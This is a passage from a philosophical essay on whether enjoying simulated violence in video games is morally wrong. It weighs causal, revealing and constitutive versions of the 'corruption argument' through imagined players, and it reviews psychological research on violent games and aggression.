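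Gooskens concedes that the line between player and character can break down. He imagines an actor who plays a rapist with alarming conviction and later tells his flatmate that he was really aroused. The flatmate would rightly feel what Gooskens calls moral discomfort. Gooskens finds someone who regularly plays a rape game more disturbing still, because an actor has something to convey to an audience, while the player is alone and probably playing for the arousal. Danaher replies that if the player's own desires can take over like this, they can hardly be merely as-if desires, and the case against moral judgement, which depends on the line between player and character, fails.

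Gooskens seems to be right that a player who knows the bystander is an image can't intend to kill her, but seems to be wrong about pleasure, because the player's enjoyment is real. If anything becomes a habit, it will be that enjoyment, so the next question is what people enjoy when they pretend to kill.

When a member of the public asked whether capturing pieces makes chess immoral, the philosopher Antony (2007) replied that people who condemn violent games assume they know whether the attitudes a player indulges carry over into life, which is an empirical matter. In chess there is hardly any such attitude to carry over, because players feel nothing about the pieces they capture. Children who play at war are closer to case D, since they do pretend to shoot people. But a child who is pretend-shot counts to ten and gets up, and what they enjoy is mostly running, hiding and arguing about who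 is dead. If one of them starts to enjoy making the smallest boy cry, an adult steps in, because that cruelty is real.

A novelist may spend years imagining a murderer's thoughts and describe every blow. She usually has to imagine the victim as well, and she can write the murderer's glee without sharing it. An actor is more like the player because he uses his own body and acts out the killing moment by moment. Some actors deliberately summon the feelings of the people they play. Yet people don't generally worry that a long run of *Macbeth* will turn its star into a murderer. Davnall, who elsewhere compares players with performers, imagines an actor who spends his spare time alone, rehearsing scenes from *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's racist film. This actor's behavior is alarming, and Davnall thinks the solitary player resembles him more than an actor at work.

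The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that the player is doing anything wrong. The actor would go through the same motions to prepare a lecture on how propaganda works as he would for his own satisfaction, but the lecture would alarm us less. Going through the motions of killing is therefore not enough to practise cruelty. The player must also take a cruel pleasure in it, and we can't tell who is practising cruelty until we know which pleasures are cruel. Unless the causal version is only about numbing, it depends on an answer to that question, which belongs to the constitutive version.

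### Burning grandfather's photograph

The revealing version makes no prediction about what the player will become. Applied to case D, it goes like this.

1. The player enjoys stabbing the bystander.
2. He enjoys it because he already has a cruel or hateful attitude to real people.
3. It is wrong to have such an attitude.
4. So it is wrong for him to stab the bystander.

Bartel has since varied the example of tearing up a photograph of someone you hate to show how much the reason matters. He would do nothing wrong if he burned a photograph of his grandfather because he was clearing out old boxes, but if he burned it out of spite, we could ask whether his grandfather deserved the spite. Bartel applies this to *Red Dead Redemption 2*, a game set in the American West, in which players can meet a woman campaigning for the vote. Some players beat her unconscious and posted videos under titles like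 "Beating up annoying feminist". Bartel comments, "The player's actions may be fictional, but their attitudes are non-fictional."

The second premise is often false, as Bartel agrees. Players kill to win the game, or because the fight is difficult or beautiful to watch. One of Bartel's readers asked about a player who reluctantly kills a saintly character to get a valuable item that no one else carries. Bartel saw nothing objectionable in that, since the player has no vicious attitude, but added that he couldn't bring himself to do the same to the suffragette. Case D has the further difficulty that an anonymous bystander in a crime game needn't stand for anyone, whereas the photograph shows a particular man and the suffragette stands for a kind of person many people hate.

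Even when the second premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rash may be evidence of measles, but it isn't a second illness, and covering it with make-up doesn't cure the measles. Similarly, the stabbing may be evidence of hatred without being a further wrong. The reader who asked about the saintly character also described a friend who secretly alters a game so that every enemy looks like you, and who has spent more than a thousand hours killing them. Anyone would be horrified to discover this. But if he apologised and deleted the game, it would be little comfort, because you would want him to stop hating you and he would only have removed the evidence.

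Bartel accepts a good part of this. He says that we condemn the attitude towards the person in the picture, and that a man who beats the suffragette in private, and never tells anyone, would be better off if he worked on changing his attitude. Ulbricht (2023), in *A Kantian response to the Gamer's Dilemma*, treats this as the usual way of arguing that virtual acts express something immoral but are not immoral in themselves. Bartel adds that such a player also reinforces his attitude. That would be a reason to stop, but it is a causal claim and needs the same evidence as McCormick's.

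Publishing the videos is different because other people will see the insult, and women who campaign today may reasonably take it personally. Bartel proposes a similar experiment, in which you stab the eyes out of a photograph of someone you love and leave it for them to find. As one reader pointed out, leaving it there is most of what makes this wrong. Both examples have a victim, so they don't support the corruption argument.

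The comparison with measles leaves out choice, because nobody decides to have a rash. A man may be unable to stop hating his sister, but he can choose not to spend the evening enjoying that hatred. If choosing to enjoy it is wrong, the act matters in itself and not only as a sign of the hatred, but then the constitutive version is the one that explains the wrong.

### Four people stab a flower seller

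The constitutive version also explains the Holodeck case better than McCormick's does. Suppose the man there commits one simulated murder with great relish and dies of a heart attack on his way out. He had no time to form a habit, and Nahmias's second condition can't apply because he has no future. Anyone who was uneasy about him before will probably still be uneasy.

1. The player stabs the bystander because he enjoys something about it.
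2. Enjoying that thing is vicious, whatever comes of it.
3. It is wrong to do something for the sake of a vicious enjoyment.
4. So it is wrong for him to stab the bystander.

The corruption argument depends on what the player enjoys. Suppose a flower seller's stall blocks an alley in a game. The player can wait for her to leave, walk around the square, or stab her. If he draws a knife, she begs for her life, and when she falls, her flowers scatter. Four people play the scene alone at home, and each stabs her.

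Colin is trying to finish the level in under four minutes, and walking round would take eleven seconds longer. He has heard the begging so often that he no longer notices it. He enjoys beating his record. It would be callous to ignore a woman's pleas to save eleven seconds, but Colin knows that no woman is pleading with him, so he is doing much the same as the chess player.

Ruth is playing a villain in a video game. She likes the dusk, the music and the way the crowd draws back, and she stabs the flower seller because her villain would. Bartel says he wants plenty of people to die in a horror film because it makes the film scarier, which doesn't mean he wants real killers to succeed. Ruth's pleasure is similar, and she would be horrified to learn that a real woman had been hurt. *Towards an Ethics of Video Gaming* compares crime games with flight simulators and argues that players can enjoy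 them only because the usual consequences are missing.

Ruth enjoys the scene partly because it is wicked. *Virtual ethics* (2010), a reply to Gooskens, argues that immoral games appeal to people only because they know they are crossing a moral line. Someone who saw nothing wrong with murdering flower sellers would find the scene dull. Ruth's thrill therefore shows that she has a conscience, though it may seem to count against her. It doesn't show that the thrill is harmless, since a shoplifter who enjoys breaking the rules also knows what they are, although the shoplifter breaks them in real life.

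Derek has never cared about his score in the game. The flower seller he stabs looks a little like a colleague who reported him for bullying, and while she begs he imagines the colleague begging. He has played the scene twenty times this week, and he would be delighted to learn that the colleague had really been stabbed. His pleasure is malicious because he enjoys the thought of something happening to his colleague that would be terrible for her. We can say this without predicting what he will do to her or asking whether the game has made him worse.

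Simon is the hardest to judge. Like Derek, he enjoys the begging and draws it out as long as the game allows. But he isn't thinking of anyone real. He gives money to a refuge for battered women, and if he saw a stabbing in the street he would run to help. In an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher says that a virtue ethicist can easily criticise people who enjoy certain fictional cruelties, because their enjoyment expresses something bad about their characters. But he adds that the critic must still deal with the fact that the cruelties are fictional.

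In Simon's case that is a serious obstacle. Malice is bad because it is directed against someone's good, and the flower seller has none. A defender of the constitutive version can reply that Simon enjoys suffering as such and is merely lucky that this suffering is imaginary. One test is whether his enjoyment would change if he came to believe that the woman was real. If the pleasure would turn to horror, what he likes is a kind of performance, even if his taste in performances is unattractive. If he would like it just as much, and only the fear of prison keeps him to games, he is no better than Derek. The test is imperfect, because Simon may not know or admit the answer.

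| Player and pleasure | Causal version | Revealing version | Constitutive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin: beating his record | No cruel feeling to practise, though he may grow numb | Shows nothing cruel | No vice |
| Ruth: playing a villain in a story | The same as Colin | Shows a taste for dark stories | No vice |
| Simon: the begging, with nobody real in mind | Practises cruelty only if his pleasure would survive the woman's being real | Unclear | Unclear |
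| Derek: the thought of a real woman suffering | Practises cruelty | Shows malice | Vice |

Derek is the clearest case for all three versions, which may be why people treat them as one argument, but an objection to one isn't always an objection to the others. Good evidence that players like Derek never change for the worse would defeat only the causal version. A perfectly innocent explanation of why he replays the scene would defeat both the revealing and constitutive versions, because there would be no malice to show or to enjoy. No experiment could show that it is all right to enjoy the thought of a colleague being stabbed, so experimental results can't refute the constitutive version, but they also can't help it persuade anyone who doesn't already think that malice is bad in itself.

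The argument's third premise needs a defence too, because a bad motive doesn't always make an act wrong. The police marksman who hated the gunman was right to shoot him, because saving the hostage justified the shot whatever he felt. Derek had no such justification for stabbing the flower seller a twentieth time. His only reason was malice. He could have gone for a walk, but he chose to spend the evening savouring the idea of a woman's death. It seems fair to say that he shouldn't have done so, as well as that he is an unpleasant man.

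Derek's act is a much smaller wrong than the one in case C. The man who stabbed the dummy had decided to kill his neighbour and believed he was doing it, whereas Derek has not decided to do anything to his colleague. He is between a man who wishes every night that his neighbour were dead and a man who goes to the house with a knife, but much closer to the first. If his colleague found out, she could reasonably refuse to share an office with him, but it is less clear that he would owe her an apology for what he did in his own living room.

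### Flattery on virtual killing

In *May Kantians commit virtual killings that affect no other persons?*, Flattery (2021) tries to show that some virtual killings are wrong without relying on the player's character. He starts from Kant's rule that we should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that we could will everyone to follow. Kant judges the principle and not the result, so an act can be wrong even if it turns out to hurt nobody, as in Flattery's example of a hungry woman who steals a pastry without noticing the sign that says the pastries are free.

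According to Flattery, most people who write about virtual violence doubt that Kant's theory can condemn it when no other person is affected. He explains why with two examples. Bob ambushes a stranger outside a pub and beats him up for fun. Bob couldn't will that everyone do this, because someone would then be likely to do it to him, and as a rational agent he necessarily wants to go on existing as one. Vernor does the same thing to a computer-controlled character in a game. He could will that everyone beat up computer-controlled characters, since he isn't one. We may think badly of Vernor, who laughs throughout, but he does nothing wrong by Kant's test.

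The verdict changes if the player is mistaken about what he is shooting. Flattery describes a gunman who fires at a mannequin that police have wheeled out of a shopping centre, thinking it is an employee. He is guilty for the same reason as the man in case C. Flattery then imagines a would-be murderer in a perfect virtual reality who thinks he has logged out. The police have faked the logout, and the woman he shoots is simulated. He acted on a murderer's principle, so he acted wrongly, although he was alone in a virtual world.

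That is convincing, but it requires technology that doesn't exist and a player who doesn't know that he is playing. Flattery's more ambitious claim concerns ordinary players. Rhonda sits on her porch with a rifle and shoots at anything large that crosses her land, without checking what it is. She never intends to shoot a person, but her principle allows for it, and it is wrong because it ignores whether the target is a person. Flattery thinks that a deeply absorbed player can leave something out too. Reed has been playing an online western for hours when he corners a computer-controlled shopkeeper, who begs for mercy, and guns him down for the thrill of it. If anyone asked, Reed would say that the shopkeeper wasn't real. But Flattery argues that Reed isn't thinking about that when he shoots, so his principle is simply to shoot someone defenceless for the thrill, which nobody could will everyone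 to follow.

But a fact can guide what we do without being in our minds. Although a man undressing at bedtime doesn't think about being in his own bedroom, his principle isn't to undress wherever he is tired, since he wouldn't undress on a train. Reed's knowledge that he is playing works in the same way. It is why he doesn't fear for his life when the sheriff shoots at him, and presumably why he pulls the trigger at all. Rhonda is different because she doesn't know what is crossing her land and doesn't care. If Reed became so absorbed that he would have shot a real shopkeeper just as readily, Flattery would be right about him, but he would be in much the same position as the man who thought he had logged out.

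Flattery's test also picks out the wrong players. Reed fails it because he loses himself in the story, and Ruth would fail it if she played for long enough in the dark. Derek, who never forgets that the flower seller is an image, seems to pass. Flattery could say, as he does of Vernor, that passing the test doesn't make Derek a good man. But the theory still implies that Derek improves his position by keeping in mind that it is only a game, so it doesn't identify what is wrong with him.

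### The player or the game

In case D, a player stabs a bystander whom he knows to be an image. Under all three versions, that description alone is not enough to show that he does wrong, because it could fit Colin or Ruth as well as Derek. If he is like Derek, he commits a minor wrong with no victim in the usual sense. If he is like Colin or Ruth, he does nothing wrong, unless the evidence shows that such games numb people in a way that matters. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* would condemn all of them, since on that view simulating a wrong is disrespectful whatever the player's attitude. But the same reasoning seems to imply that children who play at being bank robbers do wrong, and it does not explain what is wrong with Derek's malice, which is a separate fault.

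All four were playing the same game, so it is hard to infer from Derek's fault that the game is at fault. Sicart (2005), in *Game, Player, Ethics*, suggests that a game may exist only when someone plays it, though he thinks its rules can have values built into them. The rules also affect which pleasures a game offers. Davnall points out that the *Grand Theft Auto* games give players many ways to be violent, few consequences and little else to do, and that this puts pressure on how they play.

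Some games leave very little room for a player like Colin or Ruth. Bartel discusses *Jesus Strikes Back: Judgment Day*, in which the player can choose to be Hitler and the mission is to kill immigrants, transgender people and feminists. He calls such games effigies. Somebody might play *Jesus Strikes Back* for the shooting or to write an article about it, but anyone who wants only a good shooting game has hundreds of others, so it is reasonable to ask why a player keeps going back to this one. Danaher similarly points out that a player of an old game with a single vile objective may have no choice about what to do once he has started, but he still chose to play it.

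The amount of blood is a poor guide to which games deserve this criticism. A very gory zombie game may offer only what Colin and Ruth enjoy, while a crude cartoon game in which the player chases people of one race off a cliff could have been made for Derek.

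## Whether simulated cruelty changes real behaviour

According to the causal version of the corruption argument, people who enjoy simulated cruelty will treat real people worse. Psychologists have tested something close to this prediction for about forty years, mostly by studying whether violent video games make young people more aggressive. If Nozick's doubts about spillover also hold for games, psychologists should find little effect.

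Suppose the boys in a town who play violent games get into more fights than the boys who don't. To condemn the games for this, a critic must show four things. The violence in the games must cause the fights, rather than, say, the late nights. The effect must be worse than that of other violent entertainment people accept, such as boxing or horror films. It must outweigh whatever good the games do. And researchers must broadly agree on all this. These conditions are demanding, and a mother choosing her son's birthday present could reasonably act on weaker evidence. But they seem about right for anyone who claims that millions of people are doing something wrong.

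### What counts as aggression

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. Craig Anderson, the psychologist best known for arguing that violent games are harmful, counts among its measures fights at school, robbery, verbal aggression, the punishment people give an opponent in an experiment, and ratings by teachers, classmates and parents. So a headline about "more aggression" may mean more robbery or more rude remarks.

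Researchers can't let students hit one another in a laboratory, so they use substitutes. In the most common one, a student believes he is racing someone in another room to press a button. The winner of each round blasts the loser with noise, and the student chooses how loud it will be. Usually there is nobody in the other room. This is a very mild version of case C, since the student tries to hurt a person who isn't there, and the volume he chooses may well show something about his intentions. But he may also turn it up because the game is competitive.

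Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, point out that more than 125 published papers have used this task and that researchers have scored it in more than 155 ways. One paper might use the average loudness of the blasts and another only the loudness of the first. A researcher who tries several scoring methods is more likely to find an apparent effect even if there is none.

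Questionnaires are a cheaper way to measure aggression. A teenager might rate how well the sentence "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person" describes him. But some teenagers exaggerate for fun, and those who always tick the most extreme box will report a lot of both gaming and fighting. A few dozen of them can make gaming and fighting look correlated when they aren't. Asking parents avoids this problem, but parents don't see fights that happen away from home.

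Counting real fights comes closest to measuring what the causal version of the corruption argument predicts, but serious violence is so rare that a survey of a thousand schoolchildren will include very little of it.

### The 2010 meta-analysis

In the meta-analysis *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of about 130,000 people and concluded that playing violent games is a cause of aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and of reduced empathy. In the experiments they rated best, the correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was 0.21.

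Journals have often preferred striking results, which can distort a meta-analysis. An experiment on forty students will produce a statistically significant result only if it finds a large effect, so if small experiments that find nothing go unpublished, the published ones will overstate the effect. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder found this pattern in Anderson's data. The smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, and the group rated best excluded nearly all the experiments that found no effect.

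*The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* concluded that bias had led researchers to badly overestimate the short-term effects. It put the true correlation at no more than 0.15 and possibly as low as 0.02, with one method giving 0.08. If 0.08 is right, an experiment needs about 960 people to have a good chance of detecting the effect, compared with 140 if Anderson's figure is right. Most of the experiments rated best had fewer than 140.

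Anderson and two colleagues replied that bias had inflated the results only modestly. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder did not dispute that people who play violent games also report more aggression, but they questioned whether fifteen minutes of play in a laboratory makes anyone more aggressive.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

The correlation would be 1 if how much a boy played predicted his aggression exactly, and 0 if it didn't help predict it at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in aggression, meaning its spread among people, that goes along with differences in play. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent goes along with other factors, such as temperament, family and friends.

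A correlation of 0.1 explains only one per cent of the variation in aggression, but it looks bigger when we count people. Suppose there are 1,000 players and 1,000 non-players, and we call the more aggressive half of the 2,000 children aggressive. If 550 players and 450 non-players are aggressive, the correlation is 0.1. A headteacher would want to know about that difference of 100 children. The correlation is still a poor guide to any one child, since assuming that a player was aggressive would be wrong 45 times in 100.

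Anderson compares the effects of games with medical ones, such as that of second-hand smoke on cancer, to show that small correlations can matter. The arithmetic is fair, but unlike cancer, a blast of loud noise in a laboratory test of aggression is not a serious harm. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, a reply to Anderson's meta-analysis, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) argued that correlations of about 0.15 were too weak to justify its conclusions.

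### Following children for years

McCormick's argument concerns habits, which take longer than fifteen minutes to form, so long-term studies are a better test of it. These studies measure children's aggression, record which games they play, and measure their aggression again months or years later. Researchers can then allow for the possibility that some children were aggressive before they started playing.

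In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies of this kind, with more than 17,000 participants. *New Study Claims to Find Link Between Violent Video Games and Adolescent Aggression* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that the participants were aged 9 to 19, and that the acts counted included fights at school and hitting someone outside the family. Those who played violent games became slightly more likely to commit such acts. With the usual adjustments, the correlation was 0.078, equivalent to 0.6 per cent of the variance.

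Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, repeated the analysis with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They published their methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. They found a correlation of 0.059. The average was 0.026 in studies that measured aggression in a standard way and 0.113 in those that used their own measures. In the ten best-designed studies it was 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also smaller in longer studies, although a habit ought to strengthen with practice.

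Drummond and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to mean much, and admit that this cutoff is controversial. One reviewer of their paper wanted 0.04 and another 0.2. They also scored studies higher for using a measure of aggression that clinicians had checked against outcomes such as arrests or conduct disorder. Games might make children shove one another more without giving anyone a conduct disorder, and such a measure could miss that.

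Przybylski and Weinstein asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which games they had played in the past month and for how long. They used official age ratings to measure how violent the games were, and asked a parent or carer about each teenager's behaviour. After adjustments the correlation was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10. That range excludes Anderson's 0.21 but not Prescott's 0.078.

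Their adjustment for how aggressive the teenagers said they were in general is also open to question. If games make people more aggressive in general, that adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Before any adjustment, the correlation was 0.078, though a little of that arises because boys both play more violent games and behave more aggressively.

| Study | What it pooled or tested | Correlation | Share of variance |
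|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | The experiments they rated best | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017 | Anderson's experiments, corrected for bias | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.04% to 2.3% |
| Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018 | 24 long-term studies | 0.078 | 0.6% |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 long-term samples | 0.059 | 0.35% |
| Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019 | One survey of 1,004 teenagers | 0.01 | 0.01% |

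### How far researchers agree

Researchers on opposing sides of the video game debate disagree less about the size of the effects than about how to describe them. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele re-examined the competing meta-analyses, and the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* reports that most of the effects were slightly greater than zero. Mathur and VanderWeele saw "considerable consensus in favor of consistent, but small, detrimental effects". That describes the averages fairly but leaves open whether the small effects come from the games or from faults that the studies share.

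The American Psychological Association has moved towards a similar position. Its task force linked violent games to aggressive behaviour and reduced empathy but, as *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) notes, found too little evidence to connect them with delinquency or crime. Etchells, Gage and colleagues (2016) report in *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder* that 230 scholars wrote to the association in 2013 to object to policy statements based on such inconsistent research. In a revised resolution in 2020, the association affirmed a small, reliable link between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence of a causal link with violence.

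Researchers largely agree that violent games don't turn people into killers, but they disagree about whether the games make people slightly nastier. A dispute over one set of Czech data shows why this has been so hard to settle. In *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) surveyed 3,010 teenagers every six months for two years. They tested whether teenagers who played more violent games than was usual for them later became more aggressive than was usual for them. This compares each teenager with himself, so differences between teenagers, such as temper or home life, can't explain the result. They found no evidence of such an effect.

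Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and concluded that teenagers who played more violent games did become less empathetic. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko and colleagues reply that this result disappears when the analysis accounts for how aggressive the teenagers were at the start. They also found errors in the reanalysis. For example, it averaged one participant's game violence scores of 2, 4 and 3 as 4 instead of 3. Their own results varied somewhat with how they scored the games, but no scoring method consistently supported the theory that the games do harm.

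Other researchers attribute results like theirs to mistakes of method. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) describes data that link violent games to aggression once researchers code the games more carefully and stop controlling for too many variables. Both sides therefore accept that the answer depends on choices about method. This is a reason to think that any effect is small, because a large effect, such as that of drunk driving on crashes, is clear without debates over how to code the data.

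Lacko and colleagues' deeper criticism of the General Aggression Model is that it doesn't specify how large the effect of violent media should be or how long it should take. According to the model, violent media bring aggressive thoughts to mind more easily, which makes aggressive acts more likely. When teenagers become more aggressive during a study, the model's defenders attribute the change to the games, and when they don't, the defenders say the harm must have happened before the study began. McCormick's argument has the same weakness, since Aristotle never said how long it takes to acquire a vice.

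### Giving people violent games to play

To show that violent content causes aggression, researchers have to vary the violence and keep everything else the same. Some popular comparisons don't do this. *Relationship of Digital Game Addiction with Aggression and Anger* (2025), a meta-analysis of ten studies, gives a correlation of 0.531 between game addiction and aggression, which accounts for 28 per cent of the variance. But an addict may be irritable because he sleeps badly or because his parents limit his play, and the game he is addicted to may be a non-violent one, such as a football game.

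Games that differ in violence may also differ in speed or difficulty, even if people play them for the same time, and a player who keeps losing may be cross because he feels incompetent. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that addressed this problem by altering a single shooting game. The researchers randomly assigned 275 male students to a violent or less violent version, which was either hard or easy. An assistant posing as another participant then provoked each student, who had a chance to retaliate. Neither violence nor difficulty affected retaliation. The session lasted fifteen minutes, so the experiment is a better test of whether games put people in an aggressive mood than of whether games corrupt them.

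In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) reported a longer trial that randomly assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, to play the peaceful household game *The Sims 3*, or to play nothing. They tested aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes and much else before and after, and again two months later. Chance could explain any differences between the three groups. Johannes (2022) complained that most studies of violent games rely on what people remember of their play instead of measuring it. Johannes and colleagues found that playing shooting games did not lead to more aggression, according to PsyPost's *Playing violent video games does not appear to have a meaningful impact on aggression*.

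Some critics worry more about numbing, which psychologists call desensitisation, than about aggression. The review *Kill the Enemy* (2025) describes mixed results. In some experiments, players' hearts and skin reacted less to violent pictures after a violent game, and a brain signal that normally follows a striking image was weaker. Other experiments compared violent and peaceful versions of the same game and found no difference.

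A weaker reaction to pictures doesn't show that a player would walk past a real stabbing. Researchers in Vienna and Stockholm came closer to testing this by measuring how adults responded to another person's pain. Over several weeks, some participants killed characters in a game, while others photographed characters in a version with the violence removed. According to Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientific study suggests violence in video games does not negatively impact adults' empathy* (2024), the violent game had no noticeable effect on empathy or on the brain activity behind it. This is good evidence that a few weeks of violent play doesn't numb adults, though children who play for years might be different.

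Virtual reality could also make a difference, because a headset makes it harder to forget one's own body. *Virtual reality aggression assessment with social interaction* (2025) cites evidence that headsets provoke more anger than flat screens do. But anger during a game is not a lasting change of character. The worry is reasonable, but there won't be much evidence on either side until researchers follow people through months of violent play in a headset, as Kühn did with ordinary screens.

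All these trials control which game people play, but not why they enjoy it. Most of the adults Kühn assigned to play *Grand Theft Auto V* presumably played like Colin or Ruth, for the challenge or the story. McCormick's argument applies mainly to people like Derek, who stabs the flower seller while imagining his colleague. If one player in a hundred were like Derek, and the game made those players much worse but left the rest unchanged, the average would barely move. The trials are therefore strong evidence against the claim that violent games corrupt players in general, but weak evidence about whether savouring the imagined death of a real person night after night makes someone worse.

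### Rare acts and millions of players

A very small effect can still do a lot of damage if enough people are exposed to it. In a hypothetical country with ten million players of violent games, suppose 2 in every 1,000 players would commit a serious assault in a given year even if they had never played. That comes to 20,000 assaults. If playing raised each player's risk by 5%, to 2.1 in 1,000, the games would cause another 1,000 serious assaults that year.

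The extra risk for each player is 1 in 10,000. If researchers compared players with an equal number of non-players, the correlation would be about 0.001, and they would need more than six million people to have a good chance of detecting it. None of the studies above could have detected such an effect, so a finding of "no effect" doesn't rule out that some people get hurt.

This reasoning worries people for good reason, but it applies equally if gaming reduces violence. If gaming keeps some young men out of the pub on a Friday night and lowers their risk by a twentieth, the same ten million players commit a thousand fewer assaults. Films seem to have a similar effect. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found in 2009 that assaults in the United States fell on days when more people went to see violent films, probably because potential attackers were sitting in a cinema instead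 of drinking.

If a small statistical link to aggression were enough to condemn violent games, it would condemn a good deal of television too, and nobody has shown convincingly that games are worse. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* links violent television in the preschool years to boys' own reports of hitting and threatening people eleven years later. Critics also have to weigh any harm against the pleasure that games give. A thousand assaults would outweigh a great deal of fun, but a few more rude remarks might not, and the evidence linking games to rude remarks is much stronger than the evidence linking them to assaults.

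### Letting off steam

Some players say that violent games make them less aggressive by letting off steam. This is usually called catharsis, Aristotle's word for what tragedy does to its audience's pity and fear. McCormick also draws on Aristotle, but for the opposing idea that practising cruelty makes us cruel. Allen Wood objected to Kant that if torturing puppies made us kinder to people, Kant's argument would make it a duty. If the players were right, the same objection would apply to violent games. A duty to others to stab flower sellers on a screen would be less shocking, because nobody suffers, but it would still be odd.

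The evidence for catharsis is poor. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* attributes the belief to players mistaking a better mood for released anger. A man comes home furious with his boss, shoots people on a screen for an hour, feels better and concludes that he has got rid of his anger, though an hour of tennis might have improved his mood just as much.

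In 2002, Bushman tested whether venting reduces anger by making people angry and letting some of them hit a punchbag while thinking about the person who had annoyed them. The people who hit the punchbag ended up angrier than those who sat quietly. This experiment is closer to Derek's game than anything in the trials, because these people attacked a harmless object with a real person in mind. The result suggests that Derek's game sustains his hatred, at least for a while. It doesn't show that the game makes him more hateful in the long run.

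The Czech study found some signs that teenagers became less aggressive after playing more violent games. Teng and Bushman called these effects small. Lacko and colleagues object that some were larger than the harmful effects their critics had taken seriously. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but effects that appear only under some scoring methods are weak evidence for catharsis too.

### Soldiers and simulators

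Armies pay for games because they expect soldiers to learn from them. Sparrow and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's armed forces spent about 8 billion dollars on simulation in 2014. Some products aim to teach more than marksmanship, such as *True Faith and Allegiance*, which is supposed to teach army values. Yet defenders of recreational games say that what players do in a game doesn't affect how they behave outside it, even though some titles, such as *Full Spectrum Warrior*, had both military and civilian versions. Sparrow and colleagues consider three ways of reconciling this defence with the military's use of games and reject them all.

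People learn a lot without trying, so games could influence players who only want to have fun as well as soldiers who are trying to learn. The army makes some of its games enjoyable so that soldiers will keep playing them off duty. Some military simulators are more realistic than other games, but others run on ordinary computers with ordinary controllers. Realism may matter for learning to fly a plane, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that a conversation alone can change what a person cares about.

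The remaining suggestion is that games teach skills without changing character. An experiment Bushman reported in 2018 fits this well. People who had just played a shooting game were more likely to aim at the head of a human-shaped target. They had learned where to point a gun without coming to want to shoot anybody. Sparrow and colleagues reply that skills and character are hard to separate, because someone who learns a skill also comes to value the activity and adopt its goals. A trainee heart surgeon, for example, has to make it her aim to cut through the breastbone.

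A surgeon cuts open chests only in an operating theatre, and doing it all day gives her no wish to do it elsewhere. A player's goal of stabbing a flower seller may belong to the game in the same way. Sparrow and colleagues argue more convincingly that it would be strange if games were the only medium that could never change anyone's character, since people hand out Bibles in the belief that books can. But most people who read murder mysteries don't commit murder, and the comparison with books shows only that some games could change some players.

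Changing someone's behaviour through a simulation can be hard even when that is the aim. *The use of virtual reality in forensic‐correctional psychiatric settings* (2026), a review, describes a Dutch trial with 128 psychiatric patients who had a history of aggression or current problems with it. Half of them had sixteen one-hour virtual reality sessions in which they practised handling provocation with characters a therapist controlled. They reported better control of their anger at first, but the improvement had gone three months later, and staff had seen no drop in aggressive behaviour. If sixteen hours of deliberate practice with a therapist did not make these men less aggressive, it is harder to believe that sixteen hours of *Grand Theft Auto* would make an ordinary player violent. The comparison isn't exact, because habits of aggression may be easier to pick up than to lose.

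### People who are cruel to animals

Criminal records link cruelty to animals with violence against people, as Hogarth's prints of Tom Nero did. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 people who had not. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent crimes against people, but they were also more likely to have committed property, drug and public-order offences, which we would not expect if hurting animals taught them specifically to be cruel. Their cruelty to animals was also no more likely to come before the violence than after it, whereas Nero's came first.

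These findings fit the revealing version of the corruption argument better than the causal version. A man who is reckless, angry and indifferent to others may kick his dog, then steal a car, and then hit his girlfriend. The kick is evidence of his character, and his girlfriend would have been wise to take it as a warning. But it needn't have made him any worse, since he might have hit her even if he had never kicked the dog.

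Similarly, part of the link between games and aggression may exist because aggressive teenagers choose violent games. Comparing each teenager with himself, as the Czech researchers did, is one way to separate that possibility from an effect of the games.

A virtual act can also be a sign of what someone will do. *Virtual Triggers Real Reactions* (2025) describes a test in which young people in a juvenile detention centre put on headsets and met simulated peers who left them out of a group. Those who reacted more aggressively committed more violent breaches of the rules over the next two months. The study had only 43 participants, and their reactions to three other scenes, including one in which a peer provoked them, did not predict such breaches. The session gave them an occasion to show how they behave when they feel rejected, and is unlikely to have made them violent.

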